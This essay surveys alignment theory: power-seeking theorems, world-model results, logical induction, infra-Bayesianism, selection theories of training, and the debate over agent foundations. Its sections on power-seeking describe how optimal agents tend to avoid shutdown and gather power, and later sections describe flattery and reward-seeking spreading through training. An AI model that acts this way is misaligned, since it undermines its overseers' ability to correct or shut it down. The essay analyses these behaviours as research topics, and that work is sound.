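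Nick Bostrom and others have argued for the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to stay alive and gather resources, because it can achieve little otherwise. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this thesis for MDPs in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They fixed how an environment works, left the reward open, and asked what the optimal policy would be for most reward functions.

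One of their examples is the video game Pac-Man. In a simplified version, going left leads to a ghost and death, and going right lets the player choose between a cherry and an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have rewards of 10, 5 and 0, in some order. Death gets the 10 in only two of the six possible orders, so going right is optimal in the other four. If a living player could reach 999 endings instead of two, staying alive would be optimal in 999 of every 1,000 orders.

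In the theorems, "most" means that for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. The proof pairs these rearrangements by swapping rewards. For example, if a reward function makes death the best outcome, swapping the rewards of death and the cherry gives one that makes survival best.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the average reward per step that an optimal agent could get after leaving it, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

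POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and V(s) is the highest discounted total reward available from s. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With ten states to choose from, its power is 10/11.

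"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, the first action tends to be optimal and to lead to more power. For agents that maximise their average reward over an endless run, the copy only has to include the places where the agent could end up. Shutdown is a single dead end, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions whenever the agent could end up somewhere else.

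This doesn't mean such an agent would take power from people, and Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when it would. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. Counting rearrangements gives each one equal weight, whereas designers choose rewards with care.

### From optimal policies to retargetable ones

The obvious objection is that nobody trains optimal policies. Training may stop far short of the optimum, and real tasks rarely let an agent see everything relevant. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), addresses part of this objection by extending the results to policies within a fixed amount of the optimum.

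Turner later saw a deeper problem. Reinforcement learning uses reward to decide how to adjust a network, but the resulting network may not be trying to get reward, especially in situations unlike its training. In the forum post *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, Turner wrote that the original paper makes the mistake of treating reward as the agent's target "super strongly".

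Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, therefore dropped optimality altogether. They consider any procedure that takes a setting θ and produces an outcome. The setting might be a reward function, but it could also be the position of a dial. Let p(A | θ) be the probability that the outcome is in the set A. The procedure is "retargetable" from A to B if there is a rearrangement φ of the settings that reverses every decision in favour of A:

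if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(B | φθ) > p(A | φθ)

Since φ never turns two settings into the same one, at least as many rearrangements of any setting favour B as favour A. If there are n ways to reverse each decision, and they all lead to different settings, at least n times as many rearrangements favour B as favour A.

A program that always picks death isn't retargetable, but one with a dial numbered 1 to 6 that picks death at 1 and fruit at every other number is, even though it has no goals. Turner and Tadepalli extend the idea to learning algorithms with the example of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms and little reward. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no change of reward can retarget it. Suppose a better algorithm can reach three more rooms, where there is a sword, and stays in the first room only if a key is worth more than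 a sword. Swapping the two values makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be easier to retarget, and will therefore produce agents that seek power under most reward functions.

The weaker condition covers far more procedures, but its conclusion depends on what the setting controls. Suppose four of an agent's five possible moves kill it. Most settings lead to a fatal move if training attaches reward to the moves themselves, but to survival if it attaches reward to what happens afterwards. Turner and Tadepalli recognise this difference, and think that advanced systems will be retargetable over outcomes because that makes them useful. This is a plausible assumption about training, but they don't prove it.

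In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár assume that training gives the agent some goal, and consider every reward function for which its behaviour in training was optimal. If the agent never faced shutdown in training, its behaviour there reveals little about how much it values the states it could reach by avoiding shutdown, so the counting argument applies to those states. This brings back the assumption that the agent optimises something, which Turner had come to doubt, but the goal no longer has to be the training reward.

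Philosophers disagree about how much this supports the fear that AI systems will seize control. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a strong enough version of the thesis. Preferring to avoid a ghost is very different from planning to disempower humanity. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a more general framework from decision theory to defend a "kernel of truth" in the thesis. It concludes that the results are more likely to predict agents' behavior when they have a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power. Most AI systems have no such chance today, so the theorems may be least informative about the systems we can test.

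### What a competent agent must know

Besides the power-seeking results, which describe what agents tend to do in a given environment, there are theorems about what a competent agent must have learned. In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that if an agent keeps making good decisions (has low regret) under a wide enough range of changes to how parts of its environment work, it must have learned an approximate causal model, meaning a model of which variables affect which. The model's errors shrink with the agent's regret, and an optimal agent's model is exact.

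Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that pursue many goals in one fixed environment. The environment is a fully observed Markov process, which is an MDP without a reward. The goals are sequences of up to n simple steps, such as reaching a certain state. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem guarantees that somebody who can see only the agent's policy can work out an estimate P̂ with

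|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimate comes from asking the agent to choose between bets. Suppose a door opens 30% of the time when the agent pushes it.

1. Give the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It has to push the door 100 times, and the door must open either at most k times or more than k times. The agent's first move commits it to one of the two.
2. Repeat this for every k from 0 to 100. A good agent picks "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large.
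3. Find where it switches, and divide that k by 100.

An optimal agent switches when k is about 30, so an observer learns that the door opens 30% of the time without seeing the door. An agent with a failure rate of 20% may pick the less likely result only if that result is at least 80% as likely as the other. For this door, that allows a mistake only when k is 29 or 30. The general bound is looser, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.07 when n = 101.

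A theorem about optimal agents alone would not have applied to real ones. Allowing for failures extended the result to imperfect agents, and the proof also supplies algorithms for extracting a model from a policy. The result still depends on long goals, because an agent that looks only one step ahead can be optimal without its policy revealing the transition probabilities.

The theorem also doesn't establish how the agent stores what it knows. A network may have nothing inside it that resembles a map, even though its choices determine one. AIQI, the universal agent that predicts only its own returns, isn't a counterexample, because it pursues a single reward and the theorem requires success at many goals. The larger limitation is that the theorem assumes a fully observed environment and success at every goal in a very large set, including odd ones like the door bets. Nobody has shown that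 today's language models meet those conditions.

### Beliefs that nobody can keep exploiting

An ideal Bayesian agent knows every consequence of its beliefs. It can be uncertain about a coin flip, but not about the billionth digit of pi. Real reasoners have to bet on mathematical statements they haven't had time to prove, and nobody knew the best way to do this. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI set a weaker goal than optimality in a theory they called logical induction.

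"Logical Induction" treats beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. Every day, a separate process proves more theorems and the market sets new prices. Traders are programs that decide quickly, in polynomial time, how many shares to buy or sell at each possible price. A trader's holdings have a range of possible values because some statements are still unsettled. The trader exploits the market if those values never fall below some fixed limit but can grow without bound. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader exploits.

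A surprising amount follows from this one condition, and most of the proofs work by describing a trader who would otherwise get rich:

- Prices settle down. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 each time.
- In the long run, prices obey the laws of probability. If two statements contradict each other but their prices always add up to $1.20, a trader can sell a share of each, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.
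- Prices follow frequencies when there is no better pattern to find. Suppose the market keeps charging 30 cents for statements that a certain distant digit of pi is 7. If one in ten of those digits is a 7, a trader who sells these shares gains an average of 20 cents on each. By limiting its bets to a small part of its money, it can profit without end.
- Prices can run ahead of proof. If a fast program lists only true theorems, a trader can buy shares in each as it appears. The market must learn to price them near $1, even if their proofs would take far too long to find.

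Garrabrant and colleagues also showed how to construct such a market. Their algorithm lists all the traders, gives each one a limited budget, and combines them into a single trader in which the later ones have less and less money. Each day it finds prices at which the combined trader can gain at most a tiny amount, whatever turns out to be true. For example, if the only trader buys below 60 cents and sells above 60 cents, the algorithm sets the price at 60 cents and no one trades. Such prices always exist by a fixed-point theorem, which applies because traders must change their orders smoothly as prices change.

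The logical induction algorithm finds its prices by searching through possible combinations. With only 100 statements and prices in whole cents, there would be about 10²⁰⁰ combinations to try. The guarantees also hold only in the long run. A trader with a complicated program starts with very little money, so the market can take an enormous time to correct the mistake that trader would exploit. Logical induction therefore gave researchers a precise account of what good beliefs about mathematics would be like, but no method anyone could run on a problem of realistic size.

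It also gave no rule for choosing actions. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer addressed this in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces an endless series of decisions and considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward for it. In one construction, the hypotheses compete in an auction with their promised rewards as bids. The agent takes the option recommended by the highest bidder whose balance covers its bid. That hypothesis then pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

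A hypothesis that promises 0.9 for an option worth 0.5 loses 0.4 each time it wins and soon runs out of money, while one that promises 0.5 breaks even and can continue indefinitely. A rational agent, in this sense, must keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis that promises more than the agent is getting, and may reject one only if the promised reward does not arrive. This solves a repeated version of the choice between $5 and $10 that troubled agents that search for proofs, because some hypothesis will promise $10 for taking the $10, and the agent will test it and receive $10.

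The algorithm needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, so it is much closer to being practical to run than a logical inductor is. However, its guarantee is about average reward over infinitely many decisions. The agent also has to try each promising hypothesis repeatedly, which is risky if one bad option could destroy it. As with asymptotically optimal agents, the theory works best where mistakes do little harm.

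### Planning for the worst of several possibilities

Logical induction doesn't require an agent to know all of mathematics, but an agent also needs hypotheses about a world larger than itself. Infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy and Appel's theory of learning with incomplete hypotheses, is meant for this case. For example, a hypothesis can specify that every second bit in a sequence is 0 and leave the others unspecified. An agent can then learn to bet on the bits it understands, even if no computer could predict the rest.

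Formally, each hypothesis is a set C of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy π with the best worst case over the set:

maximise over π: min(μ in C) E(μ, π)[U]

Here E(μ, π)[U] is the expected utility of following π if the distribution is μ. Suppose a parcel robot's belt is one of two types, and the robot has no probabilities for which type it is. On type 1, half of all shifts start with a harmless rattle. On type 2, only 10% start with a rattle, but the belt will then jam if the robot runs it fast. The robot loads 10 parcels if there is no rattle. After a rattle, it loads 8 parcels on type 1 and none on type 2 if it runs the belt fast, and 2 on either type if it runs it slowly.

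| Plan if there is a rattle | Type 1 | Type 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run fast | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Run slow | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 | 6 |

The best plan is to run fast. But suppose the robot hears a rattle and then chooses the speed with the best worst case from that point on. Running fast might now load nothing, while running slow loads at least 2, so the robot would abandon its plan.

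Kosoy and Appel prevent this by changing how the agent updates. For each distribution, the agent keeps the probability of what it observed and the expected utility from the cases that didn't happen. After a rattle, the robot remembers a probability of 0.5 and a utility of 5 for type 1, and a probability of 0.1 and a utility of 9 for type 2. Running fast is then worth 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 9 for type 1 and 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 for type 2, so its worst case is still 9 and the robot keeps to its plan. An agent that follows updateless decision theory reaches similar conclusions by not updating at all.

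Regret also needs a new definition, because an agent can't be expected to match the best policy for a world that it only partly describes. Kosoy compares the agent with what the true hypothesis guarantees. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.5, while the average payout of another may be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7 and can change every round. The guaranteed value is 0.5 per round, so an agent that always plays the first machine has no regret, even if the second averaged 0.7 throughout. This weaker standard makes guarantees possible in worlds the agent can't fully model, but an agent can meet it while missing large gains above the guaranteed value.

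Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves regret bounds of this type for problems like the slot machines. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) treats a much broader class of problems and works out which of them an agent can learn with sublinear regret, growing like N^c after N rounds for some c below 1. Unlike logical induction's guarantees, such bounds can show how fast an agent learns. But the 2025 results don't address how much computing time the agent would need.

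### Prediction by a fast algorithm

Infra-Bayesianism belongs to Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt to turn alignment problems into questions about what agents can learn and how quickly. Kosoy described the gap between theory and practically relevant algorithms as the most serious criticism of the agenda when announcing *Stringological sequence prediction I* on the Alignment Forum. The proposed answer is "compositional learning theory", the search for efficient algorithms that learn large patterns made of smaller ones. Kosoy's first rigorous work on it, *Ambiguous online learning*, studies a learner that may give several answers at once. An answer like "A or B" counts as correct if one of the two is right and the true rule forbids neither.

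*Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) goes further and gives efficient algorithms for predicting the next symbol in a deterministic sequence. The number of mistakes they make depends on the sequence's complexity, by one of two measures.

The first measure is the size of the smallest "straight-line program" that produces the sequence. Such a program can only write single symbols and join strings it has already made. For example, to produce the Thue–Morse sequence, which begins 0110 1001, the program starts with the strings 0 and 1. At each step, it joins the two latest strings in both orders to make two longer ones. After 20 steps, and only about 40 joins, each string is more than a million symbols long.

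An automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The second measure is the number of states in the smallest automaton that can compute any symbol in the sequence from its position. The Thue–Morse sequence needs two states. Its automaton reads the position in binary and changes state at every 1, so the symbol is 0 if the number of 1s is even and 1 if it is odd. Several families of sequences that mathematicians have studied for other reasons are simple by these measures.

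Kosoy's algorithms can't learn most of the patterns that Solomonoff's prior can, such as the digits of pi, but a computer can run them. Context trees, which Veness and colleagues used to approximate AIXI, also predict efficiently, but they use only recent symbols, whereas a straight-line program can repeat a string from any distance back. Kosoy calls the work a first major step, but it is still far from an agent, because it covers only sequences without randomness and the learner doesn't act.

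### How traits spread during training

Turner's self-criticism raised the question of what training produces if it doesn't simply produce an agent that wants reward. None of these guarantees answers it. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has called for research on a theory of training that could forecast when a model is likely to develop scheming tendencies, so that developers could intervene in time. In late 2026, several groups approached the question of what training produces with mathematics from evolutionary biology, asking how common a behaviour becomes during training, whether or not it is the best one.

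The basic tool is an equation that George Price published in 1970. Suppose a trait is either present or absent in each of a model's answers, and let s be 1 or 0 accordingly. Let w be the factor by which a training step changes an answer's weight. The change in how common the trait is equals

Cov(w, s) / E[w]

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with the trait tend to gain more weight than the others.

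For example, suppose 10% of a model's answers flatter the user. The flattering answers are correct 60% of the time and the others 50% of the time, and a training step doubles the weight of every correct answer. The average weight is then 1.6 for flattering answers and 1.5 for the rest. The covariance between flattery and weight is 0.1 × 0.9 × (1.6 − 1.5) = 0.009, the overall average weight is 1.51, and the share of flattering answers rises from 10% to 10.6%, even though the step rewards only correctness. If the step is repeated many times, the share levels off at 11.8%, because by then nearly all answers are correct and flattery no longer goes with higher reward.

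*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested Price's equation on a policy with a short, fixed list of possible outputs, trained with GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. Traits associated with higher reward spread, those associated with lower reward declined, and the equation closely matched both changes. This is reassuring but not surprising, because the equation is an accounting identity when researchers can list every output and calculate its change in weight. It is easier to use the equation to explain a change after the fact than to predict one.

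*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tries to forecast how a language model's behaviour will change during reinforcement learning, using measurements made before it begins. In the forecasting model, each batch of training adds κη × π × Ā to the log-weight of a behaviour, where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā (the advantage) is how much better than average those attempts score, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. A behaviour seen in half of all attempts with an advantage of 0.1 gains five times as much per batch as one seen in 1% of attempts with an advantage of 1. The report found that the starting frequencies were informative but could change dramatically, and that including the advantage made the predictions more accurate. It compared predicted and actual gains across 318 training runs.

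Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026) gives a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which separates and measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception, wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They checked the framework on several training set-ups and models. They want to find which pressures spread misaligned traits, so that developers can remove those pressures instead of training away the resulting traits.

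It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a model gets 1,000 training steps. If they are all on one task, a trick that works only on that task can be reinforced 1,000 times, as often as a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. If the steps are spread over 100 tasks, each trick can be reinforced only 10 times, while the general habit can still be reinforced 1,000 times. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, even a very rare tendency to reason about reward becomes dominant if training is diverse enough. Multiplying the diversity by a fixed factor can offset each tenfold drop in the tendency's starting probability.

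The selection theories address the worry behind the power-seeking theorems in a different way. Turner and colleagues counted how many goals would favour a behaviour, which requires a description of the environment but no data about any particular model. The selection theories require such data and cover only behaviours that a model actually tries, but developers can check the theories' predictions during an ordinary training run. The theories do not guarantee that the result will be safe, and they apply only to traits that someone has thought to measure. If a behaviour never appears in the samples, the covariance is zero, and the equation cannot show that the behaviour might appear later.

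## Should theory begin with a solution that needs unlimited computing power?

Alignment researchers have long disagreed about whether theory should start with measurements of real training runs, as the selection theories do, or with agents that nobody can run, as AIXI, UDT and logical induction do. Most of the argument concerns agent foundations, the branch of theory that includes decision theory, logical induction and embedded agency. LessWrong's topic entry *Agent Foundations* describes its subject as "fundamental confusions about intelligent agents" and notes that people disagree about whether alignment requires clearing them up.

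### The argument for unbounded solutions

Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument for looking for an unbounded solution first has four steps:

1. If people can't solve a problem with unlimited computing power, they can't solve it with limited computing power either.
2. In that case their difficulty isn't a shortage of computing power. They are confused about what work a solution has to do.
3. Nobody knows how to write a program that would be a well-behaved AI, even on an impossibly large computer.
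4. So researchers should work on the confusion first, by looking for unbounded solutions to parts of the problem.

Yudkowsky's example of such confusion is an 1836 essay by Edgar Allan Poe about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. Poe argued, correctly, that a person was hiding inside. He also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because each step of a calculation follows from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the last. A faster machine would not have helped Poe, because he hadn't thought of searching through the possible moves, which gears could do in principle. Yudkowsky thinks Shannon was able to describe perfect play in 1950 mainly because of what Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others had worked out about computation since Poe's essay.

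The first step is sound, because a big computer can run any program that a small one can. But it doesn't establish that people will find an unbounded solution before a practical one, since anyone who finds a practical solution has found an unbounded one at the same time. Having an unbounded solution also may not help much. For example, engineers didn't derive language models from Solomonoff's ideal predictor. Practical work can also succeed without a formal ideal, as when Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do backflips without a formula for a good one.

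Yudkowsky could reply that a robot can safely fail at backflips thousands of times, while people may get only one chance with a very powerful AI. This is a serious reply, but it adds a fifth premise to the argument, which is that mistakes will be too severe to learn from. People who expect to learn from the mistakes of weaker systems can accept the first three steps and still reject the conclusion.

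Assuming unlimited computing power is not strange in itself. For example, a standard theorem says that neural networks can approximate any continuous function if they are allowed to be as large as necessary. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that an unbounded solution is nearly a practical one, since in chess the practical solution took decades longer. He also accepts that errors are harder to notice when nobody can run the code.

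### Two ways to miss the problem

Yudkowsky warns that theory that assumes unlimited computing power can simplify away the hard part of a problem or hide it in an undefined term. The tiling agents problem shows how both can happen. The problem is to find the simplest agent that would, by its own reasoning, choose to build a successor with the same goals. An AI system that redesigns itself would face this choice repeatedly.

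With unlimited computing power, an agent could simulate each possible successor exactly and build one whose actions it likes. This needs no new ideas, because exact simulation removes the hard part of the problem. But an agent has to be larger than anything it simulates exactly, so each generation would be smaller than the one before. Yudkowsky's remedy is to identify exactly what is wrong with such a solution and add a requirement that rules it out. Here, the agent must be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what it will do. People do something similar when they trust a chess program to win without being able to predict its moves.

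Someone could try to meet this requirement with a formula. The agent builds the successor with the highest U + R, where U is the expected utility of the actions the agent can foresee and R is the expected utility of all the others. This leaves the problem unsolved despite looking precise, because the whole problem is calculating R, and nobody could write a program to do that on any computer. Yudkowsky's own example adds a similar term to an agent like AIXI, to cover actions that damage the agent itself, such as dropping an anvil on its head. He suggests testing a proposal by trying to write the program, at least in outline. A chess programmer who relied on "the ideal goodness of a move" would get stuck when writing the code to calculate it.

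In a better attempt, the builder and its successor each act only when they can prove in Peano Arithmetic (PA) that an action is safe.

1. The builder has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.
2. The successor acts only if PA proves the action safe. So the builder needs to know that if PA proves an action safe, then it is safe.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this about an action only if it can already prove that the action is safe.
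4. The builder therefore has to check every possible action in advance, which is what it was trying to avoid.

Löb's theorem lets two FairBots cooperate, but it also makes it hard for an agent to trust a successor that uses the same axioms. A builder with stronger axioms can trust a successor that uses PA, but then each generation has weaker axioms than the last. If the first agent has three extra layers of axioms, each of which lets it trust the layer below, the third successor has only PA and can't approve a successor that also uses PA.

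This version of the problem avoids both failures, because every term is defined and something difficult remains. Yudkowsky concedes that the difficulty may come from the use of logic and might not affect agents that reason with probabilities, but he thinks the problem at least sets a clear challenge for anyone who believes that probabilities would solve it. About nine years passed before anybody tried to build a running model of the problem, and James Payor was still explaining a small result about it in 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026) uses tiling agents to illustrate why the field moves slowly. The commenter argues that programs are so varied that most questions about them are intractable, and that mathematicians make progress only where there is more structure.

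### Altair's case against experiments

If nobody can run these agents, it is unclear what experiments could add. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, argues that for now they would add very little. Altair, who works in the field, describes it as neither quite mathematics nor quite science, because it uses mathematical methods to understand something in the real world. The argument rests on three claims:

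- Agency, like computation, doesn't depend on what a system is made of, so researchers can study it without examining any particular system.
- The powerful agents that matter don't exist yet, and building one as an experiment could be fatal. Existing AI models don't show the behaviour in question.
- Researchers already have enough information from decades of living among agents. What they lack is an understanding of that information.

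Altair's main precedent comes from computer science. People invented programming languages that could express any computation before they had built computers that could carry one out, and they worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before quantum computers existed.

A long reply under the essay disputes the second claim. People and language models are both agents to some extent, and language models are easy to test. If a theory doesn't help explain either, there is little reason to trust its claims about future AI. A theory of agents should also help answer the factual question of how closely any of these systems resembles an ideal agent. The house-building experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues support this reply, because they showed how badly a "noisily rational" model predicts people's moves, which everyday experience with people had not made obvious.

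Altair answered that the reply exaggerated the position. Altair had used "experiments" to mean running code on current models, not every kind of contact with reality. Altair worries constantly about whether assumptions match the world, and intends to test a theory once there is one that makes strong claims. After a little over three years of work there wasn't one yet, and Altair wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more years. This position is easier to defend than a general case against experiments, but it only postpones them.

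In *Alignment needs empirical evidence*, Beren (2022) thinks the evidence has to come first. Beren agrees that researchers need theory, because they want methods that will still work on systems nobody has built yet. But scientific theories have historically grown out of a large base of evidence and constant exchange with practice, so Beren wants researchers to produce small, contained examples of deception and other dangerous behaviour in current models, study them, and generalise from there. A defender of theory might answer that Darwin, Carnot and Shannon hardly depended on quick experiments with the latest technology. But they knew a great deal about real species, engines and telephone lines.

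Another commenter compared agent foundations to string theory, which physicists can't test because it concerns energies far beyond their reach. A researcher replied with a prediction that had apparently come true: language models do reasonably well at predicting sequences drawn from Solomonoff's prior, without extra training for the task. The researcher called the evidence very loose, but it shows that a theory that assumes unlimited computing power can suggest an experiment on an existing system.

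### Forgotten theories and forgotten experiments

Other readers doubted Altair's claim that Turing developed the theory of computation in order to build better computers. They said Turing wrote his 1936 paper to settle a question in pure mathematics, whether a mechanical procedure could decide which statements of logic are provable. Altair had not been very confident about the history and welcomed the correction.

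If the readers are right, Turing machines are an example of pure mathematics that later proved useful. According to the long reply under Altair's essay, such examples are a selected sample, because people remember the mathematics that found a use and forget the rest, which is nearly all of it. The famous successes are therefore weak evidence that a new theory will prove useful. Elegance is also a poor guide, because for every elegant theory that describes the world, countless others don't.

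One commenter answers that people forget failed experiments too, and that the value of a success matters as well as the success rate. Suppose one experiment in ten succeeds, and one theory in a thousand. If a successful theory is worth 10,000 successful experiments, the average theory is worth 10 successful experiments and the average experiment only 0.1. If a successful theory is worth only 10 successful experiments, the average theory is worth 0.01, less than the average experiment. Nobody knows the real figures, but the commenter thinks they favour theory, and cites relativity, information theory and Schrödinger's prediction that genes are stored in an "aperiodic crystal".

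The critic replied that a failed experiment is useful because people learn from it to drop an idea. A theorist who never runs experiments can keep proving things about the wrong idea indefinitely. Scientists also tested and corrected the theories on that list before relying on them.

Proofs can make theorists drop an idea, so the critic goes too far in saying that only experiments can. Leike and Hutter proved that Pareto optimality is an empty guarantee and that a bad prior can ruin AIXI. Those theorems showed that the definitions didn't do what Hutter had hoped. But no theorem can show that real AI systems fail to fit a definition, so the critic is right that experiments are needed to find the errors that matter most in practice.

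### Productive mistakes

Conjecture's *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022), by Adam Shimi, argues that researchers shouldn't expect to begin with a correct solution of any kind. Copernicus's theory that the planets go round the sun didn't at first predict their positions as well as Ptolemy's older system. Complexity theorists have learned more from asking why some problems are hard than from waiting for solutions. Shimi takes the idea of a productive mistake from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who envied his friend Yutaka Taniyama for making many mistakes, "mostly in the right direction". Their conjecture later led to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

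Shimi would not have bet on any existing alignment proposal but wanted more work on many of them. For example, Shimi wasn't sure that the rearrangements of rewards counted in Turner's work on power-seeking resemble how people choose goals in real life, but thought the formal version had made such questions easier to see. Shimi also worried that infra-Bayesianism doesn't address how to learn what people value, but expected it to help with agents that are smaller than their world.

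The history of tiling agents fits this view. Exact simulation failed, and explaining why led to a better question. So Shimi and Yudkowsky disagree less than it might seem. Both expect most attempts to fail and want researchers to learn from the failures, but Yudkowsky also wants each attempt to be specific enough to run on an imaginary computer.

Shimi's examples are also a selected sample. One commenter pointed out that many great ideas first looked like garbage, but so did many ideas that turned out to be bad, and asked whether the good ones had anything in common that people could have recognised at the time. Without an answer, it is hard to follow the advice to make productive mistakes. Another objection was that ideas in the history of science only had to turn out useful for something, whereas alignment researchers have to solve one particular problem. A third commenter suggested that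 the problem might be unsolvable. Kurt Gödel showed that the complete and consistent system of axioms mathematicians were looking for could not exist. Shimi agreed that people should look for impossibility proofs too.

### Is intelligence like physics?

The case for starting with a simple ideal is stronger if intelligence follows simple laws. A LessWrong commenter illustrated this with a story about two groups of early astronomers. One group thinks the planets must follow a simple rule and tries circles. The other thinks nature is too complicated for such rules. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors find the right answer, while the second group has nothing to work on.

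Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed about the planets but doubted that intelligence is like planetary motion, which is unusually easy to put into equations and which astronomers could only watch. He asked what would happen if the two groups were sociologists studying happiness, or investors trying to find out why some start-ups succeed. In those fields, the second group can make progress by trying things, while the first may spend years on elegant equations that rest on unjustified simplifications. Ngo called the habit of treating intelligence like physics "rationality realism".

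Ngo has since changed position. In the comments on Altair's essay, Ngo endorsed something very close to rationality realism and wrote that people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. One person's change of mind isn't strong evidence, but the original doubts didn't settle the question even for Ngo, who raised them.

Rohin Shah, a machine learning researcher, gave reasons for not working on agent foundations that depend less on what intelligence is like. Even if there is an ideal reasoner to discover, he argued, researchers would have to find it, understand it deeply and use it to improve real systems before somebody builds powerful AI by other means. Shah also pointed out that UDT and logical induction did little to explain AlphaGo, which played Go, or OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. He expected them to do equally little to explain the first powerful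 AI systems. He thought those systems would be only moderately more capable than people, so developers could align them directly and use them to help solve agent foundations before building anything much stronger.

One reply was that probability theory and game theory greatly influence how people build systems that play Go, so a successful theory of embedded agents might one day matter as much. Shah accepted this as possible but thought it unlikely if powerful AI came soon. Another reply was that a capable agent must come to resemble the ideal one, or others could exploit its inconsistent choices. Shah agreed that advanced agents would be harder to exploit, but didn't think this meant they would have a simple goal or choose actions by calculating expected utilities.

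Shah's prediction about theory has held up so far. The language models that now prove difficult theorems don't rely on UDT or logical induction. This doesn't show that people can align much stronger systems without such theory, and Shah found it plausible that they can't.

*Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, a 2026 series of LessWrong posts by Fernand0, rejects the compromise that the field just needs more contact with evidence. It argues that either a non-empirical theory of agents is possible or there is no such field. One of the posts, *Bunk in AF*, imagines two people who agree that the field contains a lot of worthless work and that experiments could rescue some of it. Bob thinks the field is an illusion and wants to turn its valuable parts into ordinary empirical research. Alice thinks any young field produces failures, and that the work that needs experiments belongs somewhere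 else.

*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* (2026), an unfinished post from the series, complains that no progress in the field makes its goal feel closer, but nobody has proved the goal impossible. It proposes imitating Kant, who listed the possible ways to define God and argued that none had enough content for a proof of God's existence. Researchers could list the possible definitions of an agent in the same way, which would either refute the field or turn up a definition nobody has tried.

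The post compares agency with computation, which people study at four levels: what any machine could compute, how hard different problems are, what is feasible in our universe, and what actual chips do. This comparison gives a reason not to choose between Alice and Bob. Proofs at the first two levels need no experiments, but people need facts about the world to know when those proofs matter in practice. A theory of agents could work the same way, so asking for more evidence about where the theory applies is a reasonable compromise.

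### What cheap proofs change

Shah's plan to use AI systems for this research is no longer hypothetical. Willison (2026), on his link blog, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science for under $2,000 each. Nobody had made progress on the main result in any of them for at least a decade. OpenAI didn't say how much it spent on problems the model failed to solve.

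Some researchers think this favours theory. Developers can make AI more capable by trying many things and keeping what works, but a safety method may have to work every time, so making proofs easier to produce should help safety more than capabilities. Others reply that alignment lacks good concepts, and that a system could be superhuman at proving theorems without being good at inventing concepts. A middle view is that easier proofs also speed up the search for concepts, because researchers can quickly find out what follows from a definition.

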